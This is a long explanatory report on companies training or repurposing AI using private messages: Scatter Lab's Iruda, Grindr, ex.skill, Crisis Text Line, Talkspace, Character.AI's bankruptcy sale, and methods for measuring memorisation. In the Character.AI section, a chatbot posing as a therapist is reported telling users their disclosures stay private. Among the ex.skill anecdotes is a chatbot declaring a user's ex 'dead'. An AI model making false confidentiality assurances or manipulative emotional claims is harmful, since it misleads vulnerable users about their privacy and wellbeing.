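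It is less clear what this means for companion services that train on their own chats. Most of the romantic platforms that Zhan and colleagues studied describe this use almost as vaguely as Scatter Lab did. But people talking to a companion can more easily guess that the company might use their chats to improve it than people seeking dating advice could have guessed that Scatter Lab would use their messages to build a chatbot.

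Park, a partner in a Korean law firm, worried about the effect on companies. Companies often can't say what they will later build with the data they collect, so they describe the purpose vaguely, and the regulator may then reject the consent for being vague. Getting fresh consent later is difficult. This is a real problem for a company that has lost touch with its users, but it is a weaker excuse for Scatter Lab, which was still running both apps. After the scandal broke, it planned to use the apps' notifications to tell users about its follow-up measures. It could have used them in 2020 to ask users about Iruda, although that would not have reached the other person in each chat.

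The Commission's chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said that even the experts had disagreed about the case.

### The files on GitHub and the children's data

From October 2019 until January 2021, Scatter Lab had also published AI models on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, along with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages. The messages contained 22 names without surnames and 34 place names, and showed people's gender and whether the two writers were friends or lovers. Park and Jo both report that the place names were as specific as a district or neighbourhood. The Future of Privacy Forum says the company had left those details out, but this looks like a translation error, since Park's account is in Korean.

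Korean law lets a company share pseudonymised data in some circumstances, but the data must not include anything that could be used to identify a person. A first name rarely identifies anyone by itself, but it might when combined with a neighbourhood, a gender and a relationship, at least to people who know the couple.

The GitHub files were tiny compared with the rest of the data, but they give a rough idea of how often names appear in chats. They contained about one name for every 65 messages. At that rate, Iruda's list would have contained around 1.5 million names. The real figure could be very different, because Scatter Lab may have selected or cleaned the two sets of messages differently. The GitHub exposure was also more lasting, because Scatter Lab could switch the chatbot off but could not retrieve copies of the files that people had already downloaded.

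The company was also accused of collecting data from more than 200,000 children under 14 across the two apps and Iruda, none of which checked users' ages before they signed up. The figure combines children who may have uploaded messages that later went into the model with children who only talked to Iruda, whose users were overwhelmingly teenagers.

The penalties totalled 103.3 million won (55.5 million plus 47.8 million), about 92,900 US dollars, or roughly 15 cents for each of the 600,000 users. Scatter Lab said it would carry out the corrective measures and follow the law. A sum this small would hardly discourage another company from doing the same, so any deterrent had to come from the bad publicity, the loss of the product or a lawsuit.

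### Iruda's return

Scatter Lab relaunched Iruda in October 2022 with a generative model. The company said it had pseudonymised the training conversations and that the new chatbot no longer replied with sentences real people had written in private.

On that account, the company stopped using real sentences from private messages as Iruda's replies, but still used the messages to train the model. Whether the new Iruda could still send someone's message by accident depended on how much its weights had memorised. The relaunch did not break the company's promise of January 2021, because the company had never agreed to delete the original chats of users who didn't request it.

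Pseudonymisation means replacing names and other direct identifiers while leaving the rest of the record unchanged. This is fairly simple in a table with a column for names, but in chats people put personal details anywhere, misspell them and use nicknames. Park considered it very hard in practice to find and remove them all. Pseudonymisation also doesn't remove relational behaviour. A model trained on "Fine, Minjun, go out without me then" can still learn to sulk in the same way after the company has replaced "Minjun" with a placeholder.

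### The 2025 judgment

On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the users who had sued over the original Iruda. According to Hogan Lovells' summary, *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab (Seoul Eastern District Court's Civil Division)*, the court found that Scatter Lab had not obtained clear, meaningful consent and rejected two arguments that consent was unnecessary.

The IAPP's *Pseudonymization as a gateway to AI data use* explains that Korean law allows pseudonymised data to be used without consent for statistics, scientific research and record-keeping in the public interest. Scatter Lab therefore had to show both that the messages were properly pseudonymised and that training a chatbot counted as scientific research. The court accepted neither claim. Its rejection of the research claim may matter more in the long run, because a company can improve its pseudonymisation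 more easily than it can turn a commercial chatbot into a research project.

The awards ranged from 100,000 won (73 dollars) to 400,000 won per person. Even the smallest is hundreds of times what the regulator's penalty came to per user. The company's total bill depends on how many people sue. Paying the maximum to all 286 early applicants would have cost about 114 million won, not much more than the penalty, while paying the minimum to all 600,000 users would have cost 60 billion won. Most of those users have never gone to court, and many probably don't know whether their messages were in the collection.

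Scatter Lab has appealed the judgment, according to *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, July 2025). Hogan Lovells also lists it as under appeal, so a higher court could still change the result.

The judgment also does not rule out training on private messages without consent in Korea. Later that summer, *South Korea's top court backs data pseudonymization in national push for AI* (Lee, 2025) reported a Supreme Court decision in a case involving five SK Telecom customers, who had asked the phone company to stop pseudonymising their data without their consent. The court held that pseudonymisation should not be treated with suspicion, calling it a legitimate way to protect people that also helps make data available for developing AI. This is compatible with the earlier judgment, which found that Scatter Lab had not pseudonymised its data enough.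 A developer that did so thoroughly, for a purpose the law recognises, might be able to train on customers' messages without asking them.

### Replika in Italy

The Italian data protection authority fined Luka, Replika's developer, 5 million euros in April 2025, more than fifty times the Korean penalty. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data as of February 2023, when the authority blocked the service in Italy, and had no way of checking users' ages. The Korean regulator had ruled that Scatter Lab could not train Iruda on the messages, whereas the Italian authority left training to a separate investigation into how Luka had trained Replika's model, including what data it used and whether it had anonymised or pseudonymised them. European law may become more permissive. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed stating expressly that companies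 may rely on their "legitimate interests" to develop AI with personal data. This would let them do so without consent, unless the interests of the people concerned outweighed their own. Stricter rules apply to information about a person's sex life or health, which is common in companion chats.

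## Messages with two authors: Grindr and chatbots of former partners

A private conversation has at least two authors, but a company that wants to train on it usually asks only one of them for consent. The people who uploaded chats to Scatter Lab's dating-advice apps had at least signed up for the apps, while many of their partners had not. A dating service faces the same problem when it trains on its users' messages, and so does anyone who turns an ex's old messages into a chatbot.

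### Whose permission counts

A developer could follow one of three rules. Under an either-party rule, one person's permission covers the whole thread. A both-party rule requires both people to agree. Under an own-turns rule, the developer keeps only the messages of people who agreed.

The either-party rule has some basis in ordinary life. People show a friend a confusing text from a boyfriend and ask what it means, and few of us would insist that they get his permission first. But the friend reads the text to help, whereas a developer uses it to build a product. The rule also gives little protection to people who refuse. If one user in ten agrees to training, and people decide independently, the developer can use 19% of two-person threads ($1 - 0.9^2$). Someone who refused but has chatted with 20 people faces an 88% chance that at least one of those threads goes into training ($1 - 0.9^{20}$).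 Under a both-party rule that chance falls to zero, but the developer can use only 1% of threads ($0.1^2$).

The own-turns rule can delete everything a person wrote and still leave facts about them in the other person's replies. Suppose Sam has agreed to training and Daniel has refused. Daniel writes that his test came back positive, that his wife knows nothing, and that he is staying with his brother. Sam answers, "I'm so sorry about the test. I won't say a word to your wife. Is your brother's place the one above the bakery on Mill Street?" The developer deletes Daniel's messages, but Sam's answer still shows that the other person is married, has had bad news from a test, is keeping it from his wife, and is probably staying above a particular bakery. Replacing people's names wouldn't help, because Sam didn't use any. Considerate replies refer to what the other person said, so a more attentive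 reply from Sam would reveal more about Daniel.

Deleting Daniel's side also leaves Sam's replies without the messages they answer. If a developer keeps those messages as context, as in the example of Ana and Ben, Daniel's words are still used in training, which he refused.

For intimate messages, only the both-party rule ensures that a conversation is not used if either person refuses. The rule also makes the dataset much smaller and leaves out most people who care about privacy.

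### Grindr's plans for its users' messages

In 2024 Platformer's *Inside Grindr's plan to squeeze its users* reported, from employees' accounts, that the LGBTQ+ dating app was revising its terms of service and wanted to ask users whether it could train AI on their personal data, which might include direct messages. In December 2023 Grindr had announced a partnership with Ex-human, a startup that makes customisable chatbots. Grindr publicly planned a "wingman" that would help people with dating. Employees also described an AI boyfriend, then at an early stage, that would flirt, sext and keep up a relationship with paying users. Platformer thought Grindr would probably use the data to train the AI boyfriend.

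The bot sometimes gave racist opinions in internal tests. Grindr was still preparing to ask for users' messages at that point, so the tests are not evidence that the opinions came from those messages.

Grindr users' messages would make a huge training set. The company's chief executive, George Arison, said in 2023 that users had sent 111 billion chats in the previous year, or about 55 a day for each daily user. He also thinks people's messages may be truer to who they are than their profiles, according to an interview quoted by Global Dating Insights. By October 2024, LGBTQ Nation (2024) was reporting that Grindr would train its model in-house and ask users for permission before an AI could access their chat history.

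Grindr now sets out the rules on a help page:

| Use | Data | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Training on "special-category" data | Chat content, gender, precise location and similar details | Off unless the user agrees |
| Training on "limited" data | Age, display name, profile photos and "taps", which signal interest without a message | On, but the user can refuse |
| AI features such as chat summaries and recommendations | Both kinds | On, but the user can refuse |
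| Safety checks | Both kinds, including messages | On, and the user cannot refuse |

One Grindr switch controls both the AI features and training on limited data, so a user who wants chat summaries apparently has to accept the training too. Grindr excludes HIV status, testing dates and some other health details from AI training and features. These look like profile fields, but people also discuss their health in chats. The help page doesn't explain how Grindr would exclude such details when they appear in the messages of users who opt in.

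Balance (2026), Grindr's chief product officer, writes in *Privacy at the Core of Grindr's gAI Future* that the company's AI may process messages to produce summaries or prompts but does not train on them without explicit permission. If a user later withdraws permission, training stops only "from that point forward", and the user has to make a separate request about deleting older data.

Grindr asks each user for permission to use their own data, but its help page doesn't explain what happens to a thread between Sam and Daniel if only Sam has agreed. "Chat content" could mean Sam's messages or the whole conversation. Summaries raise the same question, because a useful summary of Sam's chats includes what Daniel said.

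### The argument for opt-in

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants Grindr to ask users before it trains AI on any of their personal data. *EFF to Grindr* (Cohen and Collings, 2026) points out that most people never change default settings. Grindr shows users a notice about AI, but its only button reads "Proceed", and pressing it leaves training on limited data switched on. The notice doesn't specify which data this covers. Cohen and Collings add that AI models can reproduce their training data, and that exposure can lead to harassment, arrest or violence for queer people.

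Grindr responds that users already have control. It asks permission for the most sensitive data, lets people opt out of the rest, and argues that even those who don't pay may benefit from better visibility and connections. The two sides agree that Grindr should ask before training on chats, but disagree about other data and about AI features that read chats without learning from them. The EFF had earlier called on all companies to get opt-in consent before processing private messages with AI at all, while Grindr's features do this by default. That default is also hard to reconcile with Arison's 2025 assurance, reported by The Decoder, that all of the AI features would be opt-in.

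The EFF is right about defaults, especially for an app whose users can face such serious consequences. But opt-in doesn't protect Daniel if the company treats Sam's permission as covering both of them.

Several of the plans have become products. Grindr sells a subscription called Edge, which includes recaps of chats (A-List), daily profile recommendations (Discover) and information about how other users behave (Profile Insights). Out's *Grindr says its $120 monthly AI plan will help you* (2026) puts the price at $120 a month. The wingman also exists, and Gazetteer SF described it as the first product of the Ex-human partnership. Grindr does not list the AI boyfriend among Edge's features, and it's unclear whether the company has abandoned the idea.

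Wells reported in *Grindr is testing an AI model that can understand and reply* that Arison has also talked about retraining open-source models on Grindr's data, which would change the models' weights. Chatbots of former partners have spread by a simpler method.

### From colleague.skill to ex.skill

The method began as an office tool. Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, built colleague.skill in under four hours, according to Jiang's *Colleague Skill*. Zhou wanted to keep a colleague's knowledge available after they quit. A "skill" is a folder of written instructions that an AI agent can load when needed.

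According to *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the program's user supplies a person's chat logs, emails or documents, and a language model extracts the person's working methods into one file and their way of communicating into another. If a reply seems wrong, the user can object that "he would not say that", and the program records the situation, the wrong reply and the right one. The paper also describes a version for personal relationships and lists its risks as overattachment, simulating people without their consent and misuse of private chats.

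Other developers soon adapted the idea to former partners. 凤凰网's *分手后最狠的一招* ("The harshest move after a breakup", 2026) reports that one of them, Xiaoman, had first wanted to talk to her late grandmother. Her project, *Ex-Partner.skill* or ex.skill, produces a file of shared memories, including private jokes and patterns of fighting, and a persona with five layers for hard rules, identity, speech style, emotional patterns and behaviour in the relationship. Users can add labels such as "clingy", "jealous" or "silent treatment". Zhou's own program for exes has six layers, and SourcePulse's *ex-skill* lists separate layers for conflict and for sensitive triggers.

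Records of arguments are valuable material for these programs. Open Skill Index's *Trending-skills ex-skill-distill*, a third party's guide to ex.skill, ranks late-night chats and records of fights above everyday messages, and recommends adding them if the persona feels generic. The description of Zhou's project (now called Distilly), reproduced on CodeKK's *colleague-skill* page, similarly describes the ideal material as covering both conflict and repair.

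If an ex used guilt appeals, a chatbot that faithfully imitates them will do the same. One person's relational behaviour then passes directly from private messages into a chatbot, although this is hardly behavioural contamination, since the user asked for a copy of the ex.

Copying a former partner also reverses the own-turns rule, because the user agrees to the project but the program imitates the other person. A developer who had to delete the messages of everyone who hadn't agreed would lose most of the material for the persona.

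### A written persona and changed weights

ex.skill doesn't train a model. Let $c$ be the conversation so far and $y$ a possible reply. The two ways of imitating someone then look like this:

$$P_{\theta}(y \mid \text{persona}, c) \qquad \text{or} \qquad P_{\theta'}(y \mid c)$$

On the left, the written persona is a prompt, like a character's description on Character.AI, and the weights $\theta$ do not change. On the right, a developer has fine-tuned the model on someone's messages, as Lee and colleagues did with the REALTALK chats, so it has new weights $\theta'$ and needs no description. *TSUBASA* combines the two approaches. It extracts facts about a user from conversations, then trains a "student" model to learn the information a "teacher" model has about that user. It aims to capture knowledge of a person rather than their manner.

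A persona can contain only what the analysing model detected and put into words. Pet names, the restaurant from a first date and habits such as "goes quiet for a day after an argument" are easy to write down, but a particular mixture of affection and irritation is much harder. The analysis may also be wrong. If it mislabels tiredness as sulking, the chatbot will imitate sulking, though the user can find that line and change it. Fine-tuning can pick up patterns that nobody noticed, such as how often someone answers a question with another question, but nobody can read the weights to check what the model learned.

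The persona may also keep some of the underlying model's behaviour. One user quoted by 凤凰网 found the AI's tone very close to the ex's, but found the AI easier to placate. The model's general training to be agreeable may have overridden its written instructions, or the user may have described someone kinder than the ex.

A written persona is also easier to undo. The user can edit it, return to an earlier version or delete it, and ex.skill has a gentler name for the delete command, "let-go". But ex.skill archives old versions at every update, so a sentence the user cuts from the current persona may remain in an earlier one.

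A personal fine-tuned model is just as easy to delete entirely, but removing a single fact, or one user's messages from a dating app's shared model, may require retraining.

Neither kind of deletion removes copies that other companies hold. Claude Marketplaces' *Create Ex* (2026), a directory entry for ex.skill, describes all data as stored locally, but Open Skill Index notes that data still goes to the user's chosen AI provider. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *crush* (2026), an audit of a similar program for simulating a crush, also found that the program sent chat screenshots to an outside provider, despite the assurance in its documentation that "Nothing is uploaded to external servers."

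### Objections and effects on users

The project's stated purpose is "personal reflection and emotional healing only", and its developer rules out harassment, stalking and invasion of privacy. Some users describe the kind of help the developer intended. Zhang (2026), in *China trend of AI replicas of exes sparks debates about emotional cheating*, quotes one who could finally say things left unsaid, and another who realised the ex was not as ideal as they remembered. A third uploaded thousands of messages and went through another breakup, this time with the chatbot, which she said helped her move on.

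Zhong, a lawyer in Guangdong, told Zhang that using an ex's chat records or posts without the ex's consent could violate personal information laws. Another problem remains even if the user obtained the messages properly. Qian and Yu (2026), in *When workers become 'skills'*, argue that data protection law mainly covers the collection and processing of personal data, not a person's tacit knowledge and ways of acting, which are harder to define. They also warn that the output comes to stand in for people who can do little to correct it. They are writing mainly about employees, but the point fits ex.skill closely because the user decides what the ex "wouldn't say", and the ex may never learn that the chatbot exists.

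The psychological objection is that a chatbot may prolong the attachment it was supposed to end. Wanqiu, a marriage consultant quoted by Zhang, didn't regard talking to a digital ex as cheating, but warned that it could get in the way of a healthy relationship with a real partner. Developers also warn users not to become obsessed, and remind them that the chatbot only represents the person they remember.

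Some accounts in 凤凰网 make those warnings easy to understand. One chatbot told a user that the man who betrayed her was "dead" and that it had always been with her. Another user supplied more than 100,000 messages from a four-year relationship, and the AI concluded that the ex had never loved them. A model can't establish that from chat logs, but the user took it as a sign that the two had perhaps been wrong for each other. A third entered records of past arguments and received an overdue apology from the chatbot. ex.skill has a hard rule against sudden apologies or confessions without evidence in the source material, presumably to prevent this kind of wish fulfilment. It isn't clear which program this user ran, or whether the old messages gave any grounds for the apology.

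A handful of posts can't show how often the chatbots help or harm. The OECD's *AI-Generated Digital Exes Spark Privacy and Emotional Concerns in China* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, found no report of actual harm at the time. Zhou and colleagues leave the question of overattachment to future studies. A useful study would compare people who were given a chatbot of their ex after a breakup with people who weren't, check how both groups were doing months later, and survey the exes as well.

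## Crisis Text Line, Talkspace and Character.AI: records put to new uses

People who text a helpline, write to a therapist or confide in a chatbot usually know who will receive their words, but are much less likely to know how that organisation will later use the record. Crisis Text Line shared helpline conversations with a company that sells customer service software. Talkspace set out to build a mental-health model from therapy records, and Character.AI is selling its users' chats in bankruptcy. As with Iruda, each organisation already held the records, so this is repurposing rather than scraping.

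### A helpline and its software company

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose trained volunteers answer people in crisis by text message. The service is free, confidential and open at all hours. In 2018 the charity spun off Loris, a company that makes software to help customer service agents handle difficult conversations.

In January 2022 Politico reported that the charity had given Loris some of its conversation data to develop that software. Crisis Text Line owned part of Loris and was due a share of its revenue, and the two organisations had the same chief executive for at least a year and a half.

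The charity said that it had removed everything that could identify texters, that they had agreed to its terms, and that Loris was a way to bring more empathy into the world. It also had a financial argument, since a free helpline needs another source of money. Critics doubted that removing names was enough to keep texters anonymous, a problem with all such records. They also doubted that texters had really consented, because the helpline sent them a link at first contact to terms that ran to about 50 paragraphs.

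Within days of the report, on 31 January 2022, Crisis Text Line announced that it had stopped sharing data with Loris and had asked the company to delete the data it held. Deleting the files would not by itself remove anything Loris's software had already learned from them.

### What agreement is worth in a crisis

Suppose Maya texts the helpline because she doesn't feel safe on her own tonight. If the paragraphs average 60 words, the terms would take her about twelve minutes to read. If she objects to one of them, her only option is to stop texting. She is also agreeing to share messages she hasn't written yet, so she can't know how private they will be.

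Many people in crisis can still make decisions, and plenty would be glad for their conversation to help train the volunteer who answers the next person. The problem is how and when the charity asked. Maya's decision to keep texting is good evidence that she accepts what a helpline has to do to answer her, such as showing her messages to a volunteer or calling an ambulance if her life is in danger, but almost no evidence that she accepts the use of her messages in software for complaints about late parcels. Tran and colleagues surveyed ordinary ChatGPT users about hypothetical cases, so their results don't settle how much such agreement is worth.

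American rules let doctors enrol an unconscious patient in a trial of an emergency treatment without consent, but only if the treatment might benefit that patient directly. The researchers must also consult the community beforehand and tell the patient or the family as soon as they can. Loris would have failed the direct-benefit condition, while Crisis Text Line's use of machine learning to move the texters at greatest risk to the front of the queue comes much closer to meeting it, although most of the benefit goes to later texters.

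The charity could instead ask people a week or two afterwards and treat silence as a refusal. It would then lose most of the data, and a follow-up message could endanger someone whose violent partner reads their phone. Texters could already have their records erased by sending "loofah", but this only helps people who know the word and remember it after the crisis.

### Talkspace and the law on therapy records

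Talkspace sells online therapy, partly through written messages, so treatment can leave a word-for-word record that an in-person session would not. In 2025 the company said it was developing a language model for mental health using its own clinical data.

Its clients started with stronger privacy protection than most app users, because American health privacy law covers their records. But the same law lets a healthcare provider use de-identified records for almost any purpose without asking the patient. The provider can de-identify records by removing 18 listed kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers and any date more exact than a year, or by having an expert certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The legal permission comes from this de-identification, whether or not the client accepted a privacy notice that mentions it.

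An American provider that properly de-identifies its records doesn't have to defend the purpose it uses them for. South Korean law is stricter on this point, so Scatter Lab also had to defend its chatbot as scientific research.

The law gives extra protection to a therapist's notes about a session if the therapist keeps them separate from the main record. That protection doesn't obviously extend to the messages between therapist and client, so a client's exact words may have less protection than the therapist's comments on them.

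Talkspace argues that people already take their problems to general-purpose chatbots, and that a model built for mental health with clinicians involved would be safer. This is plausible. If the developer trains the model to reproduce the therapists' turns, it learns from people whose job includes checking for danger and encouraging clients to cope without them, which is a much better example than Ben sulking when Ana goes to bed.

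But a therapist's reply also depends on things outside the text, such as a diagnosis or last week's phone call, and a model can copy the reassurance without the knowledge behind it. Researchers could test the claim by giving the same difficult messages to this model and several general ones, then having clinicians rate the replies without knowing which model wrote them. Even a very good result would show only that the company had a good reason to ask clients for their consent, not that they had given it.

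Clients had some reason to be suspicious before this project. In 2020 the New York Times reported claims by former employees that Talkspace's data scientists had passed common phrases from clients' transcripts to the marketing team. Talkspace disputed this. The newspaper also reported that clients couldn't delete their transcripts, because these counted as medical records. Clients who disliked a new use therefore couldn't fall back on deletion.

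### What Character.AI put up for sale

Character.AI's developer, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Under Chapter 11, a company keeps operating while a court supervises its debts and the sale of its assets. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, which left the app, the brand and the users' accounts for another buyer.

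On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million, as the opening bidder for these. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, found that the bidder had existed for one day.

According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the sale included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some chats were sexually explicit. In others, people had told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. Each chat came with the user's profile and IP address, and with a risk score if the company had flagged that user.

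Crisis Text Line and Talkspace both relied on removing identifying details. Character.AI could not do this because its users need to log in and find their own chats, so each chat included in the sale is linked to an account.

### Two promises about the chats

Character.AI's privacy policy told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but it also allowed the company to transfer personal information if the business was sold. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the company argues that the policy therefore already permits the transfer. A user who read only the first statement would have been badly misled, though a lawyer might find the policy unremarkable.

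Consumer groups tested a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes its assurance that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The model generated that sentence, not the company, presumably because a real therapist would say something similar. But many users will have asked the chatbot about privacy and never opened the privacy policy, so the assurance is good evidence of what they expected, even if it isn't a contract term.

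American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of customers' personal information if the privacy policy in force when the company filed for bankruptcy barred it from passing that information to outsiders. The court can approve a sale that goes against the policy only after an independent privacy ombudsman has joined the case, and only if nobody shows that the sale would break other laws.

Congress added the rule in 2005, after Toysmart, a bankrupt toy retailer, tried to sell customer data it had promised never to share. A Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have Toysmart's customer list destroyed, so the creditors got some money without the data being sold.

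Because the rule depends on the policy in force on the filing date, a company can improve its position by changing the policy before it files. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, reports that Character.AI updated its policy on 1 July. The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, said the company was "actively seeking to sell its assets" at the time. It called the policy "ambiguous" and wanted the company to produce the earlier versions and explain how it had told users about the changes. If the permission to transfer data was new in July, people who wrote their chats in 2024 did so under different terms.

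### The states' objection and the court's rulings

Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia challenged the sale on 23 November. They objected that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy, delete data when users asked, or tell anyone before passing the data on. They also pointed out that federal law requires a company to get a parent's verified consent before passing on the data of a child under 13. They asked the court to reject the terms and argued that any sale must leave out children's chats and other sensitive data.

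The contract largely supports their description. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the contract required a court order allowing the data to move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" and protecting the buyer from claims over past chats. Character.AI made statements in the contract about users' consent and its age checks, but those statements expire when the sale closes. If one later proves false, the buyer would have little recourse against the company, and users would gain nothing either.

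The court has given the objectors part of what they wanted. The judge at first only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman, but the court later ordered the appointment. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the US Trustee selected Lucy Thompson, a data privacy expert. In the latest ruling, in the last week of November, the judge accepted Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it, but did not approve the sale. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

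The auction took place on 1 December, and Smirks and Pangs won. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the bid at over $32 million, of which $24.7 million is cash according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The announcement also changed the most criticised part of the deal:

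| | Contract of 16 November | Announcement of 2 December |
|---|---|---|
| Adults' chats | Transfer to the buyer | Transfer to the buyer |
| Accounts registered to under-18s | Transfer to the buyer | Excluded, with their data |
| Buyer's privacy duties after closing | None | A stated commitment to "high safety and privacy standards" |

The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to close it around the end of the month.

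Excluding minors' accounts is a real concession, but it may not exclude everything that minors wrote. Someone who joined at 15 in early 2023 is now an adult, and their account may count as an adult's. The same may be true of children who gave a false age when they signed up. The states had asked the court to protect chats "created when they were minors", a broader category. Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025, which means many of the chats at issue could have been written by minors who are now adults.

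### Whether users need to agree again

Character.AI denies that the deal is a sale of data. It says that the buyer will keep the platform running, and that the chats have to move so that people can still reach their characters. This argument deserves some weight, because someone attached to a companion might find losing the whole history worse than a change of owner.

The argument is strongest for people who still use the service. According to the US Trustee's filing, Character.AI has 12 million monthly users worldwide. Even if all of them were American and had one account each, about 9 million of the 21 million US accounts would be idle in a given month. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that customers should at least have to opt into the transfer. The new owner could ask people when they next log in, which would take active users only a few seconds.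 It could leave the chats of those who never return with a custodian until a deadline for deletion.

An earlier bankruptcy shows that a buyer can accept firmer duties. According to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Memorandum Opinion*, the genetic testing company 23andMe had about 13 million customers and proposed to sell nearly all its assets to a non-profit led by its co-founder. The court approved the sale in 2025. The buyer had agreed to keep the existing privacy policy and honour deletion requests, which the November contract for Character.AI did not require.

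### Whether the buyer may train on the chats

As of 5 December, the buyer is not allowed to train on the chats because it doesn't own them yet. If the court approves the sale on the November terms, the contract would not forbid training, since, according to Hong, it does not restrict how the buyer can use or transfer the information after closing.

The absence of a ban doesn't give the buyer users' consent, and neither can a contract between two companies. The buyer's authority would have to come from the court order allowing the transfer of the chats and from whatever uses Character.AI's own terms allowed. Saubestre says that the earlier privacy policy would bind the buyer unless users agreed to new terms, which some might do in return for incentives. The states say that the deal would leave the buyer free to ignore the policy. Both can be partly right, because consumer protection law may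 hold a new owner to old promises even when the sale contract doesn't. But users would then depend on a regulator to notice and act, even though training usually happens out of public view.

The judge could remove much of the doubt by writing a rule on training into the order. That may be difficult, because the November contract also requires that the order impose no obligations the buyer hasn't accepted. An earlier draft had the same gap. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the draft contained none of the nine conditions the states had set in October.

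Smalley reports that Google offered the defunct Spirit Airlines $10 million for employees' personal data to use for training. The Consumer Federation of America worried instead that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit Character.AI's chats, according to Rijo (2026) in *What the therapist bot heard*.

Character.AI's existing models are also part of the sale. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until someone establishes how the company built the models, because they may derive from data it had no right to collect or use. The Consumer Federation cited the remedy of model deletion, which the Federal Trade Commission used in 2022 when it made the company formerly called Weight Watchers destroy algorithms built with data improperly collected from children.

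Bradbury (2026) points out in *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale* that adults who don't want their chats to go to the new owner can still delete their accounts. If Character.AI has already trained a model on those chats, deleting the account won't change the model, and the buyer will still receive it.

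## How much private text a trained model can give back

Iruda leaked private text because it sent real sentences from a stored list. A generative model has no such list, so researchers have to test how much private text its weights store.

Suppose Ben once wrote to Ana, "Mum's moving in on 4 March and I haven't told my brother." A model trained on that message might later repeat it word for word. It might instead reveal the same fact in other words, for example by writing that Ben's mother is moving in this spring and his brother doesn't know. Even if it produced neither, it might assign the sentence a higher probability than similar sentences it wasn't trained on. Someone could use that difference to infer that the message was in the training data, which researchers call membership inference.

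*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) distinguishes extraction, which means getting training text out in a model's replies, from memorisation, which covers training text that can be recovered by examining the model in any way. A model that never outputs a user's private sentence may therefore still have memorised it.

Most studies count exact repetition because it is the easiest to check, but a near-copy of Ben's message would harm him about as much as an exact one. Savine (2025), in *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, lists looser tests, such as measuring how many phrases two texts share or asking another language model whether one text rewords the other. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of Google models, found that approximate copies of training text were roughly 24 times as common as exact ones. That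 figure is for pretraining, and Google detected no personal information in the copied text.

Researchers can also overestimate how much private text a model reveals. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) points out that a model can invent a plausible email address, so the study counted only email addresses and phone numbers that matched the training data.

### Planted test strings

*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes how a developer can measure exact memorisation by planting made-up secrets in the training data. The developer chooses a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, fills in random digits, and adds the sentence to the data once, ten times or a hundred times. After training the model as usual, the developer compares the probability the model gives the planted sentence with the probabilities it gives the same sentence with other digits.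 Because the digits are random, a model that gives the planted ones a much higher probability than the others has almost certainly memorised them.

The planted string's rank is its place in the list when the candidates run from most to least probable. Its exposure is

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

where $|R|$ is the number of candidates. There are $10^9$ nine-digit numbers, and $\log_2 10^9$ is about 29.9. If the planted number ranks first, $\log_2 1 = 0$, so its exposure is about 30 bits, the maximum. At rank 1,000 its exposure would be about 20. A number the model never saw should land near the middle of the list, which gives an exposure of about 1. Every extra bit halves the number of guesses that someone with access to the model would need.

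A planted sequence can rank first among the candidates without the model generating it. In one of Carlini and colleagues' experiments, the planted number 281265017 ranked first, with about 15 times the probability of the runner-up. But the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, so a model that always chose the most likely next digit would have got the first digit wrong. Developers therefore need to measure exposure and actual recovery separately.

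Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, applied the method at OpenAI to fine-tuning on chats. They planted four-digit codes, which have a maximum exposure of 13.3. They always put the code in the assistant's reply, the part the model learns to produce. In some runs the user's message also contained the code, and in others the researchers blacked it out of that message.

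Researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B, a model with about 20 billion parameters, on customers' questions to a bank, and found that it memorised a code far more when the code was blacked out in the user's message. When the code was visible, median exposure, a measure of memorisation, stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances, because the model had learned to copy the code from the message. When the code was blacked out, the model could predict it only by storing it, and median exposure reached the maximum within 16 appearances.

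Intimate replies often contain facts that the previous message doesn't supply. If Ana mentions her clinic's address and Ben repeats it, a model trained on Ben's replies can learn to copy from the previous message. If Ben answers "How was your day?" with a diagnosis, the model can't copy the diagnosis from the question.

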